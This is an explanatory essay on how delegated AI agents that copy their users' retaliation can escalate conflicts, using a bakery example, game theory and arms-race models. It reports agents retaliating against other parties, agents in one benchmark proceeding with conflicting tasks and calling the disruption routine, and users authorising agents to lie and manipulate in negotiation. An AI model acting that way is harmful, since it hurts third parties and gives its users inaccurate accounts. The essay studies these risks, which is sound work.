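# Escalation risks when AI agents carry out their users' retaliatory and defensive preferences

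## What it means for an AI agent to carry its user's reactions

People and companies increasingly give AI systems tasks that involve dealing with others, such as driving in traffic, trading and negotiating. A *delegated agent* is an AI system that acts towards others on someone's behalf without that person approving each step. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, usually the user. Delegated agents also deal with one another, and each may carry its user's way of responding to provocation as well as its user's goals. If every agent retaliates or defends itself as its user would, a dispute can escalate even though no agent has disobeyed its principal.

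Suppose two bakeries share a loading bay, and the owners, Ruth and Tomas, each have an agent that bargains over who gets the bay at which hour. On Monday, Ruth's agent offers Tomas the six o'clock slot on Tuesday in return for Friday's. Tomas's agent takes three hours to answer because it is waiting for a flour supplier to confirm a delivery. Ruth's agent interprets the silence as a snub. Ruth has always responded to snubs by withdrawing her offer, so her agent withdraws the slot without explanation. Tomas is cautious and secures what he needs when a neighbour becomes unpredictable, so his agent books every early slot still open for two weeks. Ruth's agent then does what she would do, cancelling the swaps already agreed and complaining to the landlord. By Thursday, both vans are unloading from the street and both owners are paying for parking. Neither owner wanted this, but if they read through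 the logs, each would have trouble finding a step by their own agent that they would not have taken themselves.

Withdrawing the slot was *retaliation*, which means harming another party because that party did harm first. (Tomas's agent had done no harm, but Ruth's agent acted on what it perceived.) Booking up the early slots was a *defensive reaction*, a step to guard against another party, who may see it as hostile. *Escalation* is a sequence in which each side's response raises the level of conflict above the last, as when silence leads to a withdrawn offer, then a block booking, then a complaint. A single act of retaliation is not escalation, nor is a feud that stays at the same level for years.

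Ruth and Tomas passed on to their agents preferences about how to respond to what others do, which can be called *reactive preferences*. Ruth also has preferences about outcomes. She would rather have the bay at six than at eight, and at eight than not at all. Her reactive preference is a rule for responding to what the other side does, and she could state it without mentioning the bay. Following it can work against her preferences about outcomes, and by Thursday it has lost her the bay altogether. Some people retaliate only to teach others not to try again, and would presumably stop if that stopped working. Others think an insult deserves an answer whatever the consequences. Both groups may behave the same way, which is a problem for anyone who has to build an agent from their behaviour.

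A *faithful agent* reproduces its principal's reactive preferences without softening them. Both bakery agents are faithful in this sense, though the term isn't meant as praise. They also answer to different people, which matters because an agent that represents a user in a market can pursue that user's interest against everyone else's. By contrast, the planner, executor and reviewer agents in a single software project have separate roles but serve the same goal, as Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*.

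### Why this is not ordinary misalignment

Misalignment usually means that an AI system does something other than what its principal wants. Ruth's agent may not have been misaligned in this sense, even though she did not want her van in the street. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that if people reconstruct the intention from the result, they can call almost any harmful result unintended, and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure that no test could rule out. We therefore have to fix the target beforehand. If Ruth's target was "treat the neighbours as I would", her agent met it. If it was "get me the bay at six", the agent failed, but Ruth would have failed too had she done the bargaining herself.

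The fault lies in how the agents interact. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides terms for such faults. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. One set of payoffs describes what the agents pursue, and another describes what the principals get. A *control* problem arises when an agent fails to act in line with its principal's preferences. A *cooperation* problem arises when the agents fail to work well together, even if each is doing what its principal would want. Either problem can occur because the parties' preferences differ (alignment) or because the parties are not competent enough to satisfy the preferences they have (capabilities).

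In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car, to 3 on the motorway and 0 on the beach road. A car has an alignment problem if it takes the motorway when its passenger wanted the scenery, and a capability problem if it takes the beach road because it cannot work out the better route. Even if neither car has these problems and the passengers value the routes exactly as the cars do, both cars take the motorway and get 3 each, because it is better for each car whatever the other does (3 against 2 if the other car is on the motorway, 6 against 0 if it is on the beach road). If they had taken different roads, they would have averaged 4.

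Sourbut and colleagues turn these ideas into four measures between 0 and 1:

- Individual alignment is 1 when an agent's preferences are identical to its principal's and 0 when they are opposite.
- Individual capability is 1 when the agent plays a best response to what the others do, and it falls with the share of the attainable payoff that the agent leaves behind.
- Collective alignment is 1 when all the agents have the same preferences.
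- Collective capability, CC, measures how far the agents get beyond the worst equilibrium towards the best average payoff available. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone.) Commitments, communication, norms and institutions all count as ways of getting there.

They then prove an upper limit on what the principals lose. When every agent shares its principal's preferences and plays without error, and agents and principals count payoffs on the same scale, the limit comes down to

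loss ≤ (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀)

where w* is the highest average payoff the agents could reach and w₀ is the average in the worst equilibrium. Control has dropped out of the formula. Whatever the principals still lose, they lose because their agents do not cooperate, and no further improvement in how well each agent serves its own user will recover it.

A faithful agent may not be a perfectly controlled one. In an encounter that lasts for weeks, a strategy is a plan for what to do after every possible turn of events. If Ruth values retaliation for its own sake, her payoffs can include that, and an agent that retaliates may be playing perfectly. If her payoffs count only hours in the bay, the same agent may score below 1 on capability, because her habit of retaliating may not be the best response.

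Misreading the silence was also a small lapse of capability, and it should not be dismissed. For any size of error, however small, Sourbut and colleagues construct a game in which flawless agents reach the ideal outcome but agents that err by that much can end up close to the worst one. Still, Ruth might well have made the same mistake reading her messages at the counter, and an agent that is safe only when nobody misreads anything is not much use.

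The bakeries' trouble is an example of what *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls conflict. The paper separates conflict from miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and from collusion, where agents cooperate and should not. It defines conflict as any outcome, among parties whose interests partly overlap and partly clash, in which someone could do better without anyone doing worse. This broad definition covers wars and lawsuits, but also the depletion of a common resource. Conflict in this sense is a result, and escalation is one way of reaching it.

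Hammond and colleagues hold that aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. Miscoordination should tend to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but conflict could get worse because it comes from the tension between the agents' goals. They also think AI systems could help settle disputes by searching for agreements, monitoring them or mediating. They name vengefulness as a disposition that developers might try to reduce through the training data or the training process. A user who wants an agent that retaliates may object to that.

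Others have recently reached similar views about groups. Großmann writes that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned agents is not necessarily aligned. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group may lack the safety properties its members have. Lee and colleagues argue that agents that each pursue their own objective competently may still produce an inefficient or unstable result. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which includes a conflict among three agents with incompatible software tasks, also concludes that aligning agents individually does not ensure that they coordinate. Großmann concedes, however, that none of the studies cited to show that alignment does not compose established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. It is provable that perfectly aligned agents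 can do badly together, but it is harder to determine how often they do so in practice.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma and tit for tat

Sourbut and colleagues' proof uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For the bakeries, cooperating might mean keeping to the agreed swaps, and defecting might mean grabbing slots. In the version below, Ruth's payoff comes first in each cell.

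| | Tomas's agent cooperates | Tomas's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth's agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ruth's agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ruth's agent gets more by defecting whatever Tomas's agent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if his cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if his defects. The same is true for Tomas's agent, so both defect and get 1, when both could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out the general form, in which a player gets the most by defecting alone (the temptation, T), less from mutual cooperation (the reward, R), less again from mutual defection (the punishment, P), and the least by cooperating alone (S). Many authors also require R to be at least the average of T and S. The numbers here meet that condition, since 3 is more than 2.5, so the players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns to exploit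 each other. The dilemma does not depend on selfishness. Players who rationally pursue any goals, including goals on someone else's behalf, may all do worse by those goals than if they had not pursued them rationally.

Sourbut and colleagues show how large the loss can be even under perfect control. They set T to 1 and S to 0, and let mutual cooperation pay 1 − x/2 and mutual defection x/2. When x is 0.02, two flawless agents get 0.01 each, although mutual cooperation would have paid each 0.99. As x shrinks toward 0, the loss approaches the entire range of payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the loss is smaller, at 2 points a round out of a range of 5.

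Reactive preferences affect play only when the same players meet repeatedly, so that each can reward or punish the other for earlier moves. If the players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. John Nash, commenting on a draft by Flood, distinguished this from play with no known end, which one can treat as having a fixed chance of stopping after each round.

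Under *tit for tat*, a simple rule for the repeated game, a player cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. The rule became known through the computer tournaments Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, after Anatol Rapoport submitted it. It is a purely reactive preference that contains no payoffs, and the payoffs don't determine which such rule a person has. Two principals who agree entirely on the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can still follow different rules. One may copy the last move, while the other follows *grim* and never cooperates again after a single defection.

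The prospect of retaliation under such rules can give a self-interested player a reason to cooperate. Let d be the probability that another round follows. Against grim, a player who always cooperates can expect a total of 3/(1 − d). A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good when d is 1/2 or more. Against tit for tat, d has to be at least 2/3, because a player can defect, cooperate for one round while being punished, and then defect again, for an expected total of 5/(1 − d²). Milder retaliation therefore works only when the players are more likely to meet again. Anyone who wants to remove retaliation from an agent has to account for the loss of this incentive to cooperate.

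The same rules go wrong when an agent misreads the other side's move. If both bakery agents play tit for tat and Ruth's agent mistakes a cooperative move for a defection, it defects in the next round. Tomas's agent copies that defection, Ruth's agent copies his in turn, and neither rule contains a step that would end the exchange. Tit for tat still cannot show escalation, because each agent only returns the move it received and the game has no move worse than defection. Representing a conflict that intensifies requires a graded measure such as *reaction strength*, written k, which is how much hostility an agent returns per unit of hostility it perceives.

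### What a designer needs to find out

Anyone who designs or evaluates a delegated agent needs answers to several questions, and the later answers mostly depend on the earlier ones.

1. Which reactions does the user want, and how much of them does the agent actually carry out?
2. Given how strongly the agents react to one another, will a group of them settle down or escalate?
3. How serious is the risk where the agent will work, whether on the road, in trading and pricing, or in negotiation?
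4. When one puts the agents together and tests them, does the group behave as the calculation predicts?
5. If the group escalates, should the designer soften the user's retaliation at all? *Softening* covers any design choice that makes an agent retaliate less, later or more rarely than its principal would.
6. What ways of softening are there, and what does each cost the user?
7. How much of this does the evidence support?

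## Finding out what reactions users want and how much of them the agent carries out

The two obvious ways to find out how Ruth wants her agent to respond to a snub are to train it on her old messages or to ask her to write down a rule. The first assumes that she wants an agent that reacts as she does, and the second that she would stand by her rule once somebody had provoked her. Experiments have cast doubt on both assumptions. Even if a designer gets her wishes right, the agent may carry out only some of them, because the model it runs on has tendencies of its own.

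### Whether people want an agent that behaves like them

Driving suits this question because researchers can replay people's own driving to them without saying whose it is. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile simulated route. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through some of the same traffic in four driving styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that nobody would recognise their own driving. They scored how defensive each style was, using measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at junctions. Defensive driving here means leaving room and slowing early, which other drivers would hardly take as hostile. It is therefore unlike the defensive reaction of Tomas's agent,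 which booked up every early slot.

On the whole, the students preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did, and nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. They mostly chose the style they believed was theirs. On each task, between 80 and 93 per cent preferred the style they had rated most like their own driving, but 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which style was theirs. One student, riding in a replay of their own driving, said the car left more room than they would have. The preference for a more defensive car also depended on the situation. It was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks, and on another, in which a car ahead slowed down and forced a lane change, the students on average chose a more aggressive style than their own.

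In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) found more variety in users' preferences. They had 24 people ride with a system that closely copied their own driving, and with more aggressive and more cautious versions of it. More than a quarter preferred the cautious version to the copy, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. Making the copy less aggressive by the same amount for everyone would therefore suit some users and annoy others. People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to trust the aggressive version more than the copy, though Schrum and colleagues treat this correlation as exploratory.

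Neither study tested deliberate provocation, such as a car cutting in out of spite. The other cars were only slow or in the way. The results still weaken the case for basing an agent on its user's behaviour alone. Ruth may retaliate more than she thinks, and she may prefer an agent as patient as she believes she is. Letting riders choose the car's driving style avoids some of the guesswork, but they would need to try the styles first, because they are poor judges of which one matches their own driving.

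### Reactions chosen in advance and reactions felt in the moment

The rule Ruth gives her agent may depend on when she is asked for it. On Sunday evening, she can think about what a three-hour silence might mean and decide that the agent should wait until closing time, but if she is asked on Monday afternoon, well into the silence, she may want to withdraw the offer at once.

Several experiments suggest that the Sunday rule would be gentler. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch reported in 2019 that people who programmed a machine to play a social dilemma (a game like the prisoner's dilemma) for them cooperated more than people who played it themselves. In a 2018 study, the same researchers found that people also treated others more fairly when they acted through a machine. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues point out in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the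 collective risk dilemma* (2022) that those researchers got the same result without any programming, by asking participants to state beforehand what they would do in every situation that could arise. The effect may therefore come more from deciding in advance than from using a machine.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran a game in which six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reaches 120 units, all the players keep what they have left; otherwise, there is a 90 per cent chance that they all lose everything. Some participants played for themselves, others picked one of five ready-made agents labelled only with letters, and a further group configured an agent. This last group set the agent's opening contribution, a threshold, and how much it should give when the other five players' total contribution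 in the previous round was above, equal to or below that threshold.

Eight of the 12 groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with 13 of the 15 that picked an agent and seven of the eight that configured one. The samples are small, and if delegation made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in six.

The settings that people chose are more informative, because they show reactive preferences directly. Of the 48 people who configured an agent, about 41 per cent had it give more when the others gave too little. Only about 10 per cent chose reciprocal settings, under which the agent gave less to a group that was holding back. An agent that compensates can also stop giving when others give enough, so the choice was not purely generous, and Fernández Domingos and colleagues regard such strategies as mostly selfish.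 Retaliation is also unusually unattractive in this game, because holding back hurts the innocent along with the guilty and puts the retaliator's own money at risk. People might choose differently where they can retaliate against one party with little risk to themselves.

There are two possible explanations for the gentler choices. Planning ahead may keep revenge and the fear of betrayal out of the decision. An earlier version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), contrasts working out beforehand what one wants with responding emotionally to the other players. Alternatively, the cause may be commitment, because nobody could change their agent once the game had begun. Ruth can keep the power to overrule her agent on Monday if planning is what matters, but an override button would remove the benefit if it depends on commitment.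 The experiment cannot separate the two, since everyone who delegated both planned ahead and gave up control. Most of them said they would rather play for themselves next time, although people who had configured their own agent were more willing to delegate again.

Some of the evidence from negotiation points the other way. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked 741 people to imagine negotiating for something important, such as a car or a home. Some would negotiate for themselves, and others would program an agent. They rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7. Ten of the tactics were deceptive, involving lies, withheld information, or feigned anger or disappointment. People who expected to program an agent accepted deception more readily, averaging 4.17 against 3.86, a gap of about a quarter of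 a standard deviation. The gap appeared mainly among inexperienced negotiators. Experienced ones accepted deception about equally either way.

Participants in that study did not negotiate. In another of their experiments, participants used the same list to program an agent that would bargain with another person for a chance to win real money. Before launching it, they spent ten minutes negotiating with what they took to be someone else's agent, and they could then revise their instructions. The researchers had built this opponent to bargain either hard or fairly, and to speak either nicely or nastily. Participants who met a hard bargainer became much more willing to let their own agent lie and manipulate emotions. *Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018) had earlier described the same effect. Nasty language made no significant difference. The hard bargainer had not deceived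 anyone, so these participants became more willing to use worse tactics than they had faced, and to use them on whomever their agent met next.

The conflict with the cooperation experiments probably arises because the studies used different tasks and measures. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite other studies in which people who designed agents for trading or negotiation made them more selfish than people usually are in person. Everyone can lose together in a social dilemma, but in bargaining over a price one side's gain is the other's loss, and people may expect an agent to fight for them as a lawyer would. Authorising a lie on a questionnaire also differs from choosing a move in a game.

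Mell and colleagues suggest that a bad experience may teach people new tactics, make them want to punish bad behaviour, or give them a bleaker view of negotiation. A designer would want to treat these cases differently. Ruth's revised instructions should count for more if she has learned something about Tomas than if she is angry and will have cooled down by Tuesday. Asking her again the next day would help show which it is. Emma Young, who reported on the work for the British Psychological Society, concluded more simply that agents should become more deceptive when a negotiation gets tough. She quoted the researchers' warning that "shying away from this" in the design could leave users unsatisfied. They may be right about satisfaction, but an agent designed this way would automatically put the instructions people write just after a hard encounter ahead of the ones they wrote before it.

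What counts as softening also depends on which of the two sets of instructions is used. An agent that waits until closing time is faithful if Ruth's real preference is her Sunday rule, but softened if it is her Monday impulse. I don't expect more data to settle which preference is real, but a designer can record both. The designer could, for example, ask Ruth for her rule, put her through a rehearsal with a scripted counterpart who snubs her, and ask again. Following Basu and colleagues, the designer could then show her unlabelled transcripts of milder and harsher agents and see which she prefers.

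### How much of the preference reaches the agent's conduct

Once there is a rule, someone has to check that the agent follows it, and the user's approval is weak evidence that it does. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in the UK helped design agents to represent their preferences about energy use at home. They corrected a written description of themselves, tested the agent and refined it in an interview. Most came to feel that the agent represented them well. But when Fell gave the same scenarios to the people and the agents separately, their answers matched only some of the time. The agents were also more decisive than the people, and more similar to one another than the people were. A user who responds unusually mildly or fiercely to provocation could therefore approve an agent that responds much like everyone else's.

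How closely an agent carries out a user's preference depends partly on how it receives that preference. The agents in the common-pot game carried out their settings exactly, because each was only a short table of numbers. Schrum and colleagues' system learned from examples of driving, and reproduced people's speed with about 94 per cent accuracy and their number of lane changes with about 81 per cent. Agents built on language models usually work from written instructions, with much more varied results.

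In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had each participant write instructions for two agents, one to buy a used Toyota Camry and one to sell one. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over $4,000. Participants earned more if their agents won a larger share, and they could run unlimited trial negotiations before submitting their instructions. Because all participants had the same goal, differences in taste should not have affected the results, yet outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained with one another directly. Participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17 per cent of the variation, although the agents had no access to them. The instructions, converted into numbers that represent their meaning, explained 63 per cent.

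So personal differences between users affected the agents, but these were not necessarily differences in preferences. Part of the effect came from what Imas and colleagues call machine fluency, the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's goal effectively. Some links between personal characteristics and outcomes were even the reverse of those in direct bargaining. A designer therefore cannot assume that someone who bargains hard in person will produce an agent that does.

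Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) seems to show the reverse, that instructions hardly matter. Claude, the company's model, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted to bargain. Their answers shaped the instructions for their agents, which then traded the employees' real belongings without consulting anyone. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose deals counted, and three parallel markets supplied further data.

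Some employees had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell. The ones that did sell fetched about $6 more, but aggressive sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for that, Anthropic put the difference at about $1, which was not significant, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. With 69 people, a small effect could easily have escaped notice. The adjustment may also remove part of what a designer is looking for. If hard bargainers express themselves by naming a high price, the price is one of the routes by which their disposition reaches the agent. (They may, of course, simply have owned better things.)

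In any case, price is a poor measure of an agent's manner. One employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent wrote of wiping a tear from its eye over a second-hand folding bike. An analysis of prices might never have detected how closely it followed the instruction.

Anthropic acknowledges some tension with Imas and colleagues' results, but the two experiments tested different things. Imas and colleagues' participants wrote whole playbooks for a single car and could try them out. In Project Deal, the instructions came from a short interview and covered many kinds of household items, with a median price of $12. A single trait such as aggressiveness may make little difference even where the full instructions make a large one. Imas and colleagues also saw little difference between better and weaker models, whereas sellers in Project Deal got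 $2.68 more for the same item when their agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 rather than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with the weaker model in Project Deal rated their deals just as fair, which is another reason not to rely on users to notice a fault.

A similar disagreement has arisen over Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and people can only watch. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 148,335 agents during the site's first month. For agents with a persona description of at least 50 characters, it scored how similar the description was to each of the agent's posts and comments. A post or comment counted as a match if it scored higher than 95 per cent of random pairings, so 5 per cent of unrelated ones would match by chance. Only 5.8 per cent of posts matched, barely more than chance, compared with 11 per cent of comments.

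Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, got a very different result on the same site. They ran 13 agents for a week and gave four of them different personality files, which the software loads at the start of each session. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 words for an agent told to speak rarely to 261 for one told to explain. An agent with a contrarian file used phrases of disagreement, such as "but" or "I disagree", 32.7 times per 100 sentences, compared with 10.8 for the agent with default settings. Changing the underlying model had a smaller effect, with rates from 13.6 to 20.2 across four other models.

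Much of this disagreement comes from what each study measured. Feng and colleagues' score depends heavily on subject matter, so an agent described as short-tempered and interested in astronomy could lose its temper over cryptocurrency and still fail to match its description. More than half of the posts in their data were also templated messages for a token-trading scheme, which would resemble almost no agent's description. Wilson and colleagues measured style, which their files specified directly. However, they had only one agent in each condition, and each session of the personality experiment began with a reminder to engage according to the personality file. Together, I think the results are good evidence that a clear, prominent instruction can change an agent's manner, but weaker evidence about what an agent will do when the instruction is brief or in the background.

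### Aggression and retaliation need separate measurements

None of this establishes whether an agent will retaliate as its user would. An aggressive agent may be hostile to everybody, while a retaliatory one may be perfectly pleasant until someone crosses it. A simple formula separates the two:

hostility shown = b + k × hostility perceived

Here b is the hostility the agent shows to someone who has done nothing, and k is its reaction strength. Suppose we score hostility from 0 to 10, and one agent has b = 3 and k = 0, while another has b = 0 and k = 1.5. With a polite counterpart, the agents score 3 and 0. With a counterpart who scores 4, they score 3 and 6. A test that uses only polite counterparts would wrongly rank the first agent as the greater escalation risk.

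Telling an agent to "negotiate hard" mainly raises b, and so does giving it a contrarian personality file. In Mell and colleagues' experiment, people who met a tough opponent reacted to the provocation by giving their agents a higher b, which the next counterpart would face however that counterpart behaved. The common-pot game did let people specify a conditional response, but the only one available was to give more or less money.

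Feng and colleagues come closest to observing k in language-model agents. They used a model to label posts and comments that were openly antagonistic towards another agent. Most hostile comments got no reply, and the replies were mostly neutral. But the share of hostile comments rose from 3.6 to 13.7 per cent when the opening post was hostile, and the share in later comments rose from 11.1 to 25.9 per cent when an early comment was hostile. Both findings could hold if most agents ignore an insult while a few respond or join in. Some topics may also attract hostility from the start, in which case the later comments are not reactions to the earlier ones. Nobody knows how the agents' owners wanted them to respond, so the restraint could come from the owners' wishes or from how developers trained the models.

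None of these studies tested an agent by telling it to retaliate if provoked and then provoking it. We therefore can't tell from them how much of such an instruction an agent would carry out, how serious a provocation it would need, whether it would retaliate only against the culprit, whether an apology would stop it, or how often it would see provocation where there was none. People do misjudge agents. When Fernández Domingos and colleagues put three people and three agents in each group, 80 per cent of the people in groups that failed believed the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed slightly more.

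A designer can fill some of this gap by testing the agent against scripted counterparts at several levels of hostility, with everything else held constant, and estimating k from the slope of its responses. The same test on the user gives a target, and a test of the model without the instruction shows what it would do anyway. The share of the user's reaction that gets through is then

share carried = (k with the instruction − k without it) ÷ (the user's k − k without it)

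If the user's k is 1.2, the uninstructed model's is 0.2 and the instructed agent's is 0.7, the share is one half. A share above 1 means the agent exaggerates its user's reactions. The share is unreliable when the user and the uninstructed model react about equally, because the agent then has almost no difference to make up. It also needs to be measured again once the agent is in use, because it may change. Feng and colleagues found that, among Moltbook agents active for at least a week, the average similarity between description and output fell from 0.509 after the first day to 0.476 after the seventh.

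## Calculating whether a group of reactive agents will escalate

A designer who has measured how strongly two agents react can determine with a short calculation whether they will settle down or escalate. The calculation applies the earlier formula, baseline plus k times perceived hostility, in each round, with each agent responding to the other's last action. From here on, r stands for the baseline instead of b, because b has a different meaning in the arms-race equations below.

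### Two agents

Suppose both bakery agents have r = 1 and k = 0.8, and neither has seen any hostility yet. Each shows a hostility level of 1 in the first round, 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 in the second and 1 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.44 in the third. Each increase is four-fifths of the one before, so the level approaches a limit of 5, the level at which each agent would match the other's hostility exactly (1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5).

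If the agents differ, the outcome depends on the product of their k values. Imagine that Ruth's agent, with reaction strength k₁, shows one extra unit of hostility by accident. Tomas's agent returns k₂ units, and Ruth's agent answers those with k₁ × k₂ units. Every further exchange multiplies the disturbance by the same product, so it dies away if the product is below 1 and keeps growing if the product is above 1. (Two booksellers' pricing programs, each setting its price as a multiple of the other's, once drove a textbook into the millions of dollars this way.) When the product is below 1, Ruth's agent settles at

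(r₁ + k₁ × r₂) ÷ (1 − k₁ × k₂)

and swapping the subscripts gives the level for Tomas's agent. With r = 1 on both sides, the levels develop as follows.

| Reaction strengths | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 50 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 18.5 | 20 |
| 1.1 and 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | 1,164 | never |
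| 1.2 (Ruth) and 0.7 (Tomas) | 4.8 and 3.8 | 8.0 and 6.2 | 11.3 and 8.8 | 13.6 and 10.5 | 13.75 and 10.6 |

In the last row, Ruth's agent amplifies what it perceives, but the pair still settles because the product of the two k values is 0.84. Her agent's stronger reactions also affect Tomas. His agent settles at 10.6 even though its own rule hasn't changed, whereas both agents would settle at 3.3 if each had a k of 0.7. Ruth's agent would have that k if it carried only half of her reaction, as in the example of the share carried, and this fault would spare both owners most of the conflict.

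A pair that settles may still do a lot of damage before it does. Every row of the table shows escalation, and only the first pair stays within a scale of 0 to 10. When k is close to 1, a small error in measuring it can also produce a large error in the forecast. Two agents at 0.90 settle at 10, at 0.95 they settle at 20, and at 0.98 they settle at 50. Watching the agents for a few rounds wouldn't help much. After five rounds, the pair at 0.95 has reached 4.5 and the pair at 1.1 has reached 6.1, and an observer couldn't tell from those two numbers that the second pair will never stop escalating.

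If the baseline r is zero on both sides and nobody makes a mistake, no conflict starts, however large k is. Current agents probably don't start from zero. *ClashBench* (2026) tested agents whose tasks conflicted with another party's work already in progress. In the default condition, the agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7 per cent of runs, and in 77.7 per cent of the runs with deliberate interference. They often went ahead anyway and told the user about the conflict, sometimes describing the disruption as routine or reversible. The agents may have meant no harm, but the party they interrupted would have had something to react to.

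### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, devised a similar model to explain how countries arm against each other. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives it as a pair of equations for the arms x and y of two countries:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side is the rate at which a country's arms increase. Each country adds arms in response to the other's arms (k and l) and because of standing grievances (g and h), and cuts back because its existing arms are a burden (a and b, which Richardson called fatigue). The arms levels settle when ab is greater than kl. If a and b are both 1, this condition is the same as the product rule, and the grievances correspond to the baselines.

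AI agents may have less fatigue than governments do. A country runs short of money and its people get tired, but an agent can send another complaint at almost no cost. Suppose each agent adds 30 per cent of its own hostility from the previous round to its response, which corresponds to a fatigue of 0.7 instead of 1. The hostility of two agents with k = 0.8, which would otherwise settle at 5, now grows without limit, because each round multiplies it by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. A test that records only an agent's first reply to each provocation would miss this, so the tester also needs to measure how long the agent stays hostile after the provocation ends.

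Richardson checked his model against the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially. This is weak support for the model because, as Smith explains, spending would also grow exponentially if each country armed for domestic reasons, or if both were reacting to a third country. Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence that stable equations of this type fit military data. Data from India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both countries went nuclear.

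A designer should not worry too much about the equations' poor record with countries. Unlike a historian, who cannot rerun 1908 with a different German navy, a tester can rerun a scripted provocation as often as necessary. Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". An agent that follows a fixed rule fits that description better than a cabinet does, although an agent that reasons about each case may not.

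*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) models countries that respond late both to each other's arms and to their own. If the delay is too long, the arms swing up and down instead of settling, even when ab is greater than kl. For two identical sides with a fatigue of 1, the paper's formula for the longest safe delay reduces to π ÷ (2 × (1 + k)). With k = 0.8, this is about 0.87, where one unit is the time an unprovoked side's arms would take to fall to 37 per cent of their level if there were no delay. An earlier analysis put the limit three times too high.

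Delay is dangerous when each side responds late to its own level of hostile action. If a side cuts back promptly and only its reaction to the other is late, the delay slows the process but cannot stop it from settling. A designer should therefore keep an agent's record of its own recent conduct up to date, even if news of the other side arrives slowly.

### More than two agents

For a larger group, the designer can put the reaction strengths in a square table called a reaction matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the hostility that agent i returns per unit it perceives from agent j. Diagonal entries are zero unless an agent carries over its own hostility. The designer multiplies the matrix by the current hostility levels and adds the baselines to get the levels for the next round.

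The group settles if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is below 1. Leaving the baselines aside, this eigenvalue is the factor by which hostility multiplies each round once it has spread through the group in the pattern that reinforces itself most. For two agents, it is the square root of k₁ × k₂, which is below 1 exactly when k₁ × k₂ is. *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race* (Šiljak, 1976) derived an equivalent condition for any number of countries, using results economists had developed for markets.

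Checking agents in pairs can miss instability in the whole group. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even though each pair would be stable alone. Suppose a third bakery joins the loading bay, and every agent returns 0.6 units of hostility for each unit it perceives from each of the others. Any two of them alone would settle at 2.5. With three, each agent responds to two others and returns 1.2 times the common level, so hostility keeps rising. A fourth agent would raise the factor to 1.8.

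This example assumes that an agent reacts to the total hostility around it. If it reacts to the average instead, the factor stays at 0.6 however many agents join. The difference is easy to miss in a test with one counterpart, but it determines whether a rule that works for two bakeries will work for a market of two hundred.

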